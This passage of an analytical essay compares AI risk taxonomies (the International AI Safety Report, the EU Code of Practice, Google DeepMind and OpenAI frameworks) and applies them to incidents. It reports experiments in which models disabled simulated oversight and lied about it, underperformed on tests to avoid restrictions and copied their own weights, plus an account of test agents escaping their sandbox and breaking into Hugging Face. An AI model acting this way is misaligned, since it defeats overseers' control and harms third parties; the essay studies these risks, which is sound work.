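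The new subject, human autonomy, concerns people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage "automation bias", the habit of trusting a system's output without enough scrutiny. They also discuss AI companion apps. Tens of millions of people use these apps, and a small proportion of them seem to become lonelier.

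Some subjects that no longer have their own heading still appear in the report. The labour market section, for example, covers inequality between countries and cites an estimate that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones. A footnote lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of what the narrower scope leaves out, but does not mention market concentration. In his foreword, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's information technology minister, includes concentration of power among the edition's themes.

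The 2025 edition's scheme, unlike most others, had a place for both parts of the problem with the hypothetical hiring system, which gives women lower scores and spreads through a whole industry. The unfair scores belonged under bias, which Bengio connected with the unequal allocation of resources. The spread roughly fit the section on market concentration, which warned that if many organisations relied on a few AI systems, a single fault could cause failures everywhere at once. The 2026 edition has neither heading. Its closest match for the spread is a remark under reliability that agents built on the same model may fail in the same way.

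### What counts as an emerging risk

Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the report's scope after extensive consultation to focus on "emerging risks", which they define as risks "that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities". They chose this focus because uncertainty is high at the frontier, so careful analysis should be especially valuable there. The narrower scope also lets the report complement other work, such as that of a new scientific panel at the United Nations (UN).

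The first reason rests on what the International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities advance quickly, but evidence about their effects arrives slowly. Governments that act early may adopt measures that prove useless or harmful, but waiting may leave society unprotected. The report concentrates on the areas where scientists know least because the dilemma is worst there.

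The International AI Safety Report first selects which risks to analyze and then sorts them by the mechanism that produces them, so its categories could stay the same when the selection changed. Bias still counted as a malfunction in 2026, and a later edition could restore it without changing any definition. But the category names can mislead readers who compare editions. A claim about "systemic risks" based on the 2025 edition may concern energy use or copyright, whereas the same phrase in 2026 refers to work and human autonomy.

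The smaller systemic category is also more coherent. In 2025, several of its subjects had little to do with widespread deployment. Bengio traced the R&D divide largely to unequal access to the expensive computing power needed for development. Copyright problems begin partly when developers collect training data, before anyone uses the model. The privacy section combined accidental leaks, which are malfunctions, with criminals' use of AI to infer facts about their victims, which is malicious use. The category had partly become a collection of risks that did not fit elsewhere. Job losses and reduced autonomy match the definition better, because both depend on how many people and companies adopt AI.

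It is less clear that "emerging" explains which subjects were kept. The 2025 edition listed harms that were already well established: scams, sexual images made without consent, images of child abuse, biased output, unreliability and privacy violations. If the aim had been to cover only uncertain risks, all of these could have been removed. The later edition kept the scams, the images and unreliability but dropped bias and privacy. New capabilities don't fully explain the choice either, since researchers had recently found subtler forms of bias in general-purpose AI, and the growing computing power behind advanced models was driving up energy and water use.

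The selection more closely follows the Bletchley Declaration, the statement governments issued after the 2023 summit. As Bengio and colleagues summarise it, the Declaration associated frontier AI with misuse, control and cybersecurity, and separately recognised broader impacts on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. Following the Declaration is a reasonable way to interpret the mandate of a report that the summit initiated, but it means that a political document, as well as the state of the evidence, helped determine the report's contents.

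Carina Prunkl and Stephen Clare are the two lead writers of the 2026 edition. In 2020, Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone had broken the near-term/long-term split into four dimensions. Prunkl is not listed as a contributor to the earlier versions, so she did not introduce the three categories as a member of the team. In her terms, the edition selects risks by capabilities and certainty, then sorts them by source. Its "emerging" risks include harms that are already happening, so it does not select them by date.

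The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, has since taken up several of the omitted subjects in its *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the findings cover seven domains, including economic implications, environmental implications, human rights and democracy, and individual autonomy. The report also deals with the concentration of computing power. Among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, the United States has 75% of it and China has 15%, according to the report's figures in The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*.

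The two reports therefore complement each other in coverage but classify their subjects differently. The UN panel's domains are mostly areas of life and policy, not mechanisms of harm. An official who wants to compare bias with loss of control now has to consult both reports.

### Unreliable answers and loss of control

The two malfunctions that remain in the 2026 edition are unreliability and loss of control. Some of the evidence for unreliability comes from products that people use every day. Bengio and colleagues mention invented information, faulty code and misleading advice. Leading models can pass medical exams, but in one study models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Even this evidence has gaps, because researchers have few standard tests for agents and some faults appear only in real use.

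The report defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. This has not happened, so the evidence is largely theory and laboratory experiments. When researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs", some models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after reading that high scores would lead to restrictions. In at least one study, a model copied what researchers presented as its own code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to new servers.

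Each experiment tested one ability in an artificial setting, but an actual loss of control would require a system to combine several abilities over long periods while people tried to stop it. The International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems could not yet do this, because agents failed at longer tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. This conclusion rests on evidence published before December 2025, so it does not cover 2026 models.

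Loss of control would require an AI system with both the ability and the propensity to undermine human control, and people would have to deploy it somewhere that gave it the opportunity. The opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. A system that can rent new computers has many more opportunities than a customer service chatbot, which has few even if it behaves badly.

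Misalignment is a reason to put both risks in one category. It can arise when developers reward an imperfect substitute for what they want. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. A system can also draw the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

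Faults like these produce a wrong answer or a failed task in today's systems. In a far more capable system with broad permissions, the same kind of fault might cause it to resist correction. Since the report sorts risks by mechanism, it makes sense to group the two outcomes even though only the first is well documented.

However, unreliable systems usually fail because they cannot do a task well, whereas a system that escaped control would have to be very good at many tasks. Progress in AI may therefore reduce the risk from unreliability and increase the risk of losing control. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the first full edition from the perspective of system safety, argues that reliability is related to safety but is not the same thing. A system that pursued a harmful aim and never made a mistake would be reliable but unsafe. The 2026 edition also distinguishes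 loss of control from the undesirable behaviour of existing systems, and says it is unclear whether incidents such as an early chatbot's threat to blackmail a user foreshadow anything worse.

Bengio and colleagues discuss gaps in the evidence separately for each risk, so they can state how certain a risk is without making certainty part of its category. A reader who treated malfunctions as a single risk could otherwise dismiss false medical advice as speculation or regard loss of control as an established fact.

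Loss of control also has causes that do not fit the definition of a malfunction. The International AI Safety Report acknowledges that someone might design or instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe people should have less control over AI. A malicious instruction of this kind would be misuse by the report's definitions, but the report places it under malfunctions. The malfunctions section also covers only "active" loss of control. In the "passive" kind, people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose the ability to direct events. The report covers similar scenarios partly under human autonomy, a systemic risk. The three categories therefore only partly divide loss of control by source.

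### How the editions describe disagreement

The editions describe the experts' disagreement about loss of control differently. In May 2024, Bengio wrote that researchers debated how likely this and other large risks were. He said they disagreed because they had different expectations about how fast AI would advance, what society would do to limit the risks, and whether those measures would work.

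In January 2025, Bengio reported a broad consensus that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control. He distinguished three views about the next several years: that loss of control was implausible, that it was likely, and that it had a modest likelihood but deserved attention because it could be so severe. He added that some experts thought risks such as loss of control, large-scale job losses and AI-enabled attacks were decades away, while others thought AI could harm society as a whole within a few years. Experts still disagreed about timing within a category, even though time no longer defined the categories.

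In 2026, Bengio and colleagues describe two groups of experts. Some consider loss-of-control scenarios implausible, arguing that AI will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will detect and prevent dangerous behaviour. Others consider the scenarios likely enough to merit attention because they could be so severe. Some experts find even human extinction plausible. Bengio and colleagues no longer mention the next several years or a separate group that expected a loss of control.

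The later wording is more useful in one respect, because it traces the disagreement to different expectations about capabilities, propensities and deployment. These match the conditions for a loss of control, so a reader can tell what evidence might change a sceptic's mind. For example, a demonstration of long-term planning should matter to someone who doubts that AI will ever be capable enough, while someone who trusts monitoring would need to see systems evade it. But neither wording gives the number of experts on each side, so "some" could mean half of them or a handful.

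### Two meanings of "systemic"

The 2026 edition notes in a footnote that the European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently. The Act applies the term to risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose AI models. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) follows the Act and paraphrases such risks as large-scale threats that can affect entire societies or economies. Both definitions are limited to general-purpose AI, but the report's depends on how a harm arises, while the EU's depends on how large the harm could be.

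If a terrorist uses an advanced model once to help design a virus that could start an epidemic, the report classifies this as malicious use, because the danger comes from one person's intention and not from widespread deployment. EU law can treat it as a systemic risk because of the scale of the possible harm. If thousands of companies use highly capable models for the work of junior clerks, and some young people take longer to find a first job, the report classifies this as a systemic risk because it results from widespread deployment. EU law would treat it as one only if the harm were large enough.

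The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists risks covered by the legal term. The chairs and vice-chairs of its safety chapter describe the Code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the Act. The safety chapter concerns only the providers of the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that these providers must always assess four "specified" risks, which the table compares with the report's categories.

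| Risk | Category in the 2026 edition | One of the Code's four specified systemic risks? |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Malicious use | Yes, together with radiological and nuclear threats |
| Cyberattacks | Malicious use | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | Malicious use | Yes |
| Loss of control | Malfunctions | Yes |
| Labour market impacts | Systemic risks | No |
| Risks to human autonomy | Systemic risks | No |

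The two lists of systemic risks do not overlap. A company could truthfully say that it had assessed all four of the Code's specified systemic risks without having considered either of the two in the report. An official who knew the term "systemic risk" only from the report might conclude that the company had studied its model's effects on employment.

ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation, notes that the Code requires providers to look beyond these four risks for others to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and the well-being of society, including harms to democratic processes. A provider could therefore identify discrimination as a systemic risk, but the Code does not name it among the risks every provider must assess.

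Early drafts of the Code's compulsory list also included infringements of fundamental rights, according to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm. The European Commission still mentioned fundamental rights as an example of systemic risk in its press release presenting the Code, quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The compulsory list and the 2026 report therefore became narrower in a similar way. Both keep weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, and give less prominence to rights and fairness.

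A compulsory list may also influence what researchers measure. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, studied how safety benchmarks (standard tests) could help identify systemic risks. It found that benchmarks were still developing and that new ones were emerging for specific categories, such as the Code's four.

The taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues shows how much the EU's broad sense of "systemic" can cover. They started with 1,781 documents, analysed 86 papers and identified 13 categories of systemic risk, which range from environmental harm and discrimination to loss of control. The 2026 report puts some of these subjects under malfunctions and leaves out others. Peter Slattery of the MIT AI Risk Repository co-wrote the taxonomy, as did Prunkl, who later worked with the other meaning of "systemic" in the report.

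Uuk and colleagues list 50 sources of systemic risk separately from the 13 categories. The main ones come from gaps in knowledge, the difficulty of recognising harm and the unpredictable course of AI development. Separate lists let an analyst record several causes for one risk without deciding which one determines its category.

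## How Google DeepMind and OpenAI classify risk

The International AI Safety Report classifies risks to help governments understand them. AI companies also have to decide what their engineers should do about each risk, so they classify risks differently. In April 2025, Rohin Shah and 29 co-authors, including Allan Dafoe, who had introduced the structural perspective with Zwetsloot in 2019, published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. It explains how Google DeepMind intends to prevent AGI from seriously harming humanity. OpenAI issued a shorter statement the same year. Both documents classify risks by source, but the frameworks that developers use to decide whether a model is safe to release classify them mainly by what the model can do.

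### Four areas of risk

Shah and colleagues describe four areas, which differ in who intends the harm or knows about it.

| Area | Who intends or knows of the harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user intends it, against the developer's wishes | A hacker uses an AI system to attack critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | The AI system knows that it is causing harm the developer did not intend | A system convinces human reviewers of an answer that it knows is wrong |
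| Mistakes | Neither the user nor the system | An agent running a power grid does not know that a line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes a power cut |
| Structural risks | Nobody intends it, and no single party could have prevented it | People gradually hand over political and economic decisions to AI systems |

The last two areas, mistakes and structural risks, cover harm that nobody intended or knew about, and they differ in how long the process takes. A mistake comes from a short sequence of outputs, during which society stays roughly the same. A structural risk develops slowly enough that people would, in principle, have plenty of time to counteract it. The scheme therefore uses time to describe how long a cause lasts, not to forecast when harm will occur.

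The definitions of misuse and misalignment both refer to what the developer wants, which leaves a gap. Suppose a company's managers build an AI system to help them seize political power, and the system obeys. This is not misuse, because the developer approves, or misalignment, because the system does what the developer intended. It is not a mistake either, nor is it structural, since the managers could have prevented it by behaving differently. Critch and Russell's questions would cover this case because they concern what a technology's creators intended. Shah and colleagues do not claim that their areas are complete, and they state that the scheme is "not a categorization".

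### When an AI system "knows" that it is doing harm

The line between misalignment and mistakes depends on what it means for a system to "know" something, and Shah and colleagues use the word very broadly. They count a harm as misalignment if the system produced it for an "intrinsic reason" that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training. It is enough that researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, to detect the reason, even if the system can't put it into words.

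An extrinsic reason lies in the system's surroundings. For example, an AI system might make a normally funny joke about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral. This is a mistake because the harm depends on a fact the system did not have.

Intrinsic reasons come from either faulty training inputs or flaws in how the model processes information, and the two can be hard to tell apart. In one experiment, researchers asked a model to comment on an argument and told it whether they liked the argument. The model's assessment matched their opinion 80% of the time. The training input may have been faulty because people who rated the model's answers rewarded agreement. The model may also have a processing flaw, in which some part of it infers what the user feels and adjusts the assessment to match.

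Under this definition, biased lending is a form of misalignment. The paper's first example is software that rejects a disproportionate number of loan applications from minority groups, possibly because part of the model changes its evaluation based on an applicant's protected status. This software therefore falls into the same area as a machine that plots against its developers, although the first kind of harm is well documented and the second is largely hypothetical.

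Few people would say that a scoring program knowingly discriminates. Shah and colleagues compare this kind of knowledge to unconscious bias in a person, who may be unable to notice or describe it. The comparison makes the definition easier to understand but no easier to apply. One of their examples of a mistake is an AI system that suggested putting glue on pizza to make the cheese stick, because it had taken a sarcastic remark for serious advice. If a probe showed that the model had detected the sarcasm and repeated the advice anyway, the same answer could count as misalignment. Someone would therefore have to examine the model, not just its answer, to tell whether the answer was a mistake or misalignment.

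### Grouping risks by remedy

The four areas group harms that developers can prevent in similar ways. Shah and colleagues therefore did not use topics such as cyberattacks as their main headings. A malicious person and an AI system with bad aims may carry out the same attack, but a developer would try to stop them differently.

The main strategy against misuse is to keep dangerous abilities away from people who would abuse them. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, offer its riskiest abilities only to vetted users, watch for suspicious activity, and protect the model's weights from theft. Protecting the weights matters because anyone who has them can often remove the other safeguards with further training.

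The plan has two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train a model that pursues the intended goal. To do this, developers must be able to recognise good and bad behaviour even when the model's work is too difficult for people to judge unaided. One idea is to have two copies of the model point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. The second line of defence, in case training fails, is to limit what the model can access, record what it does and monitor it, as a company might with an employee who could betray it.

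Shah and colleagues divide loss of control among three areas, whereas the International AI Safety Report puts it under a single heading within malfunctions, even when somebody deliberately instructs a system to escape human control. Shah and colleagues class such instructions as misuse, because the defences would resemble those against terrorists who want AI to help them develop weapons. They class a system that escapes on its own as misaligned, and a gradual transfer of decisions to AI as a structural risk. This is more consistent than the report's arrangement, but readers interested in loss of control have to look in several places.

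Weidinger and colleagues, also mostly at DeepMind, warned in 2021 that the origin of a risk does not determine the best remedy. The 2025 plan avoids part of this problem by starting from the remedy. It also needs no rule for mixed cases. If a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help steal its own weights, developers can apply the defences from both areas. They would need such a rule to count risks, because they would otherwise count this case twice.

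Still, the remedies for misuse and misalignment overlap considerably. Both include monitoring and security, and the main difference is whether the developers suspect the user or the model. A red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) plays a malicious user when testing for misuse, and prompts or retrains the model to attempt harm itself when testing for misalignment.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argues in the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* that the distinction will matter less as AI systems act more independently. A criminal could tell an agent to do something harmful, and events would then look much the same as if the agent had chosen the aim itself, so he doubts that people should classify threats by who chose the aim. This is persuasive for defences that act late, such as a monitor that detects an attack on a bank. It is less persuasive for training and access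 controls, because a perfectly obedient agent would not pursue harmful aims of its own but would be very useful to a criminal.

A remedy for one area may make another worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think this conflict is avoidable in principle. Shah and colleagues' definition reduces the conflict, since a model that follows its developer's intentions would refuse to help a terrorist if the developer wanted it to refuse. But this would not help if a terrorist stole the weights and retrained the model, or if the developer's intentions were bad. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore consider good governance especially important, along with methods that make models harder to subvert.

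### Why the plan leaves out mistakes and structural risks

Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment because both involve an adversary who may look for ways around a safeguard. Mistakes involve no adversary, so ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, should work about as well against AI mistakes as against human ones. Such practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, though it is unlikely partly because Shah and colleagues set a high bar for "severe".

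They suggest several remedies for mistakes anyway. More capable systems should make fewer mistakes, and developers can keep AI out of situations where a few wrong actions would be disastrous. Developers can also check each action before the system carries it out, as with one data-centre cooling system, or introduce AI in stages, as with self-driving cars.

The plan describes two settings in which mistakes could still cause severe harm. In scientific research, an AI system might develop a dangerous technology without realising the danger. In the armed forces, competition might lead commanders to deploy AI despite extreme risks. The military case weakens the argument for setting mistakes aside, because safety practices only help if people follow them, and competition gives people a reason not to. Uber's engineers, for example, turned off an emergency brake under commercial pressure before a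 fatal crash. Such a crash does not count as severe harm under the plan, but the same pressure could affect systems that endanger many more people.

The plan excludes structural risks for a different reason. Shah and colleagues consider them a much bigger category than mistakes, and expect many to need their own solutions, including new norms and institutions that a developer cannot create alone. Their examples include AI companions that replace real relationships, growing inequality, stable dictatorships and a gradual loss of human control. They add that better alignment techniques would help indirectly. For instance, if developers could train a model to follow almost any specification, governments could regulate that specification. They describe governance as at least as important as the technical work.

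### How timelines affect the plan

None of the four areas has a date, but Shah and colleagues had to make assumptions about time to decide what to work on. They found it plausible that powerful AI would exist by 2030, but stressed that they were very uncertain. They therefore wanted an "anytime" approach, with measures that developers could put into practice quickly if necessary. This approach favours techniques that fit current methods of building AI over research that may take longer but could offer stronger guarantees, such as mathematical proofs about software. They thought that others should still pursue the slower research.

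They also had to decide how advanced a system to prepare for, and chose one that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They left superintelligence for later, along with the possibility that a system's goals will change as it thinks and forms new concepts. They expect evidence about such abilities to appear before the dangers do, and remedies to be easier to design then.

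This depends on the assumption that AI will improve without sudden jumps as developers gradually add computing power and research effort. Progress could still be fast. If AI begins to automate AI research, several generations of systems could appear in quick succession, and people might have little time to react even though each step was small. Shah and colleagues propose using AI to speed up safety research as well, but acknowledge that nobody can yet predict whether it would do so as much as it speeds up progress in AI's abilities.

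A time horizon therefore still guides the choice of risks and remedies within each area. The plan has a lower limit on severity and an upper limit on capability, and both affect misalignment. The plan excludes biased lending because harms that happen regularly do not count as severe, and it excludes misaligned superintelligence because it is too advanced. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's terms, the plan sorts risks by source and then selects among them by extremity, capabilities and certainty.

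Risks classified by source can stay in the same category when forecasts change. In April 2025, Google DeepMind researchers thought that AI models might soon be capable of cyberattacks. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's new model, given suitable tools and access, could find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. A criminal who directs such an attack is still committing misuse, whereas under the old labels people would have had to move the problem from the long term to the near term.

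### OpenAI's three kinds of failure

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes three broad kinds of failure. Human misuse is when people use AI in ways that violate laws and democratic values, such as for scams, censorship and surveillance. Misaligned AI behaves in ways that conflict with relevant human values, instructions, goals or intentions. Societal disruption covers the effects of rapid change, such as greater inequality, social tension and shifts in a society's values.

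An earlier OpenAI post, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, listed the risks as "misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption". The later statement replaces accidents with misaligned AI but has no separate category for mistakes. Its definition of misalignment doesn't require the system to know anything, and it includes actions with unintended negative consequences. The two companies would therefore classify some cases differently.

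| Case | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal uses a model to write scam messages | Misuse | Human misuse |
| A government censors its critics with AI, and the developer approves | No clear area | Human misuse |
| A model takes a sarcastic remark for serious advice and repeats it | Mistake | Probably misaligned AI |
| A model hides a failure from the people who supervise it | Misalignment | Misaligned AI |
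| People gradually leave important decisions to AI | Structural risk | Probably societal disruption |

OpenAI's definition of misuse handles the censorship case better because it refers to laws and democratic values instead of the developer's wishes. But people disagree about which uses violate democratic values, and the statement counts "political bias" among the ways to suppress free thought. Google DeepMind's reference to the developer's intentions is narrower and easier to check. OpenAI's definition of misalignment has a similar weakness, since an AI system may have to go against a user's instructions to respect other people's values.

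OpenAI does not sort these failures by time horizon. Each kind includes risks that range "from already present to speculative", and from harm to one person to an irrecoverable loss for humanity. The company used to see AGI as a sudden event and now sees it as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is continuous, developers can learn how to make the next system safe by releasing the current one and observing what happens. OpenAI's view of timing therefore affects its method, much as Google DeepMind's does. OpenAI also prioritizes risks by their impact and by how much the company can influence them today.

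Critics object to this method more than to the categories. In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) criticizes the statement for not explicitly mentioning human extinction. MIRI argues that if extinction is a serious possibility, developers should wait until they know how to avoid it, because they cannot learn from a catastrophe that nobody survives. This objection is strongest for the most extreme misalignment and weaker for scams or bad advice, where people can learn from failures and correct them.

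The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz criticises the third category in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He thinks OpenAI treats AI systems as tools and expects the disruption to resemble that of earlier technologies. He calls this view reasonable for now but plainly wrong in the long run. If capable AI systems begin to compete in the economy, society may change in ways that a category based on past technologies does not cover.

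### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

The documents developers use to decide how to handle a particular model have a different starting point. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, including Dafoe, Whittlestone and Bengio, proposed two kinds of test. One checks for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or manipulation. The other, which they call an alignment evaluation, examines a model's propensity to use its capabilities for harm.

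The two tests make it possible to study a danger before anyone knows its source. Suppose a model is very good at persuading people. A fraudster could use this ability to cheat pensioners, which would be misuse, but a misaligned model could also use it on its supervisors. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that helps plan a new city and becomes attached to a layout that most people would dislike. It persuades the planners, invents polls showing public support and hides complaints. Both dangers require the ability to persuade, but only the second requires the model to have an aim of its own. A developer who finds that a model lacks the ability can therefore rule out both, to the extent that the test is reliable.

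*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the safety policies of twelve developers. Capability thresholds are among the common elements. These are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and require new safeguards.

The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, reported in late September that it was still the newest edition, and Google DeepMind's list of versions contains nothing later. The framework has "critical capability levels" for severe harm and lower "tracked capability levels" for significant but not severe harm. The table summarises these levels but omits a lower one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

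| Capability | Threshold | How it could lead to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | The model gives people with low to medium resources enough help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats to increase expected harm on a severe scale | Misuse |
| Cyber | The model gives enough help with major cyberattacks to increase expected harm on a severe scale | Misuse |
| Manipulation | The model can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high | Misuse |
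| Stealth and situational awareness | The model understands its circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a significant loss of human control | Misalignment |
| Acceleration of AI research | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Misuse, misalignment or structural risk |
| Automation of AI research | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Misuse, misalignment or structural risk |

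Google's framework classifies risks by both source and capability. Its chapters separate misuse from AI research and misalignment, and the thresholds within them mostly describe capabilities. Earlier editions used different headings. According to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, the first edition covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. The archive's entry on version 2.0 describes an assessment of risks from misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a system hides aims that its developers do not share. The framework therefore began with capabilities and later gave more prominence to sources.

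Once a model reaches a threshold, the source of the risk affects when Google requires a review of safeguards. For the misuse thresholds, Google requires a review before it releases the model to outsiders. For AI research and misalignment, it also requires a review before high-risk uses inside the company, since a misaligned model could do damage there without any malicious user. However, Google's framework covers manipulation only as misuse, even though a model that could manipulate the public might also manipulate Google's employees.

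OpenAI follows a similar sequence. Its Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level. The announcement discusses safeguards against cyber abuse separately from alignment and monitoring. The model's capability triggers stronger protections, and the possible sources of harm help determine which ones.

OpenAI has been revising the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the company's new safeguards to the breach and to early evidence about Astra's abilities. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews between research, employee use and public release.

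Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also combines the two approaches. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for the development of new biological and chemical weapons. It treats misalignment as a separate threat. Its argument that this risk is low relies partly on a claim about capability, that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and partly on claims about how likely they are to have harmful aims. Shevlane and colleagues recommended the same combination. The report also considers misalignment that someone has deliberately engineered, where the model's bad aims come from a person's bad intentions.

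Anthropic's thresholds belong to its Responsible Scaling Policy, now in its third version. The company's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 Anthropic completed and removed one of the goals on a related list, which was to improve its own search for weaknesses in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons.

Thresholds have no dates, but applying them requires short-term forecasts. Google sets "alert thresholds" a little below its critical levels, to warn when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Tests may also be inconclusive. Mowshowitz notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's assessment of the model could not rule out that it had reached various thresholds.

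### Fairness, jobs and the concentration of power

A classification designed for technical remedies can leave out other problems. Google's framework has no threshold for discrimination, unemployment or the concentration of power, so even large expected job losses would not trigger its safeguards. Google relies on its AI Principles and other safety practices for risks outside the framework.

The developers reply that these problems need different tools and institutions. Shah and colleagues argue that structural risks require political discussion among many parties, and that society, not Google DeepMind, should decide which harms count as severe. OpenAI expects societies to decide democratically how to balance AI's benefits against its disruptive effects, and thinks many solutions will require shared responsibility.

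Developers have also addressed some of these subjects elsewhere. Cyber Daily's *OpenAI ponders the risks created by AI* (2026) describes a policy paper in which OpenAI discussed job losses and governments' misuse of AI. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) has separate chapters on technical safety, law, democracy, prosperity and the sharing of benefits. Anthropic's usage policy forbids deceiving voters about how to vote and impersonating election officials, according to Engadget's *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior' toward its AI* (2026). Unlike a threshold, however, a policy paper does not oblige a company to act when a model reaches a certain level.

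The developers' reply is most convincing for jobs. Google already has a threshold for when AI can replace a team of its own researchers at a similar cost, so measuring automation is less of an obstacle than responding to it. An engineer cannot retrain a country's clerks or change its tax system, and withholding a useful model would also deprive people of its benefits. A developer could still warn governments when a model was about to automate a large occupation, much as Google aims to inform them about serious, unmitigated dangers to public safety.

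The reply is weaker when applied to fairness. A biased loan decision is misalignment under Shah and colleagues' own definition, and developers have technical means of reducing it. The plan leaves it out because it covers only severe harms, on the grounds that developers can observe and correct ordinary harms but must prevent catastrophes in advance. But observation can miss harm that accumulates. In the hypothetical hiring system, an auditor who checks one employer at a time cannot see that every employer rejects the same women.

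The concentration of power needs other institutions, as the developers maintain, and its complexity is only one reason. AI companies could also gain power themselves, and their competitors influence how cautious they are. When Google decides whether to release a model, it may consider that similar models with weaker safeguards are already available, because its own release would then add little risk. This is reasonable for one company, but if every company reasons this way, the least cautious one can lower the standard for all of them. Google acknowledges that some of its safeguards will protect society only if other developers adopt similar ones.

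## Three real incidents sorted under each taxonomy

The six schemes are easiest to compare when applied to the same events. Three well-documented incidents seem to have very different causes: a government's scoring system, spies using a commercial AI model, and AI agents that went beyond their instructions during a test.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authorities used a self-learning "risk classification model" to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of inaccuracy, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The model could change how it worked without a programmer specifying each change. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Amnesty concluded that people of other nationalities received higher risk scores as a result, DutchNews reported in *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021).

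Dutch authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers of fraud. Most came from low-income families, and the accusations fell disproportionately on ethnic minorities. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the scandal brought down the government.

In its Dutch-language FAQ, *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), Amnesty International calls the model a small but important aspect of the scandal. An analyst can therefore classify either the scores or the accusations, and the two may belong in different categories.

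### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a spying operation that used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025. It believed the Chinese state sponsored the group responsible, which it named GTG-1002. The group chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

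Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, such as examining networks, finding weaknesses and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, including the move from examining a network to attacking it. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

These figures come from Anthropic's account of the misuse of its own product, and outsiders cannot easily check them. The day after publishing its summary, the company corrected a claim that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. Claude had made thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second.

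### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but many of them found ways to communicate and get online, and they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

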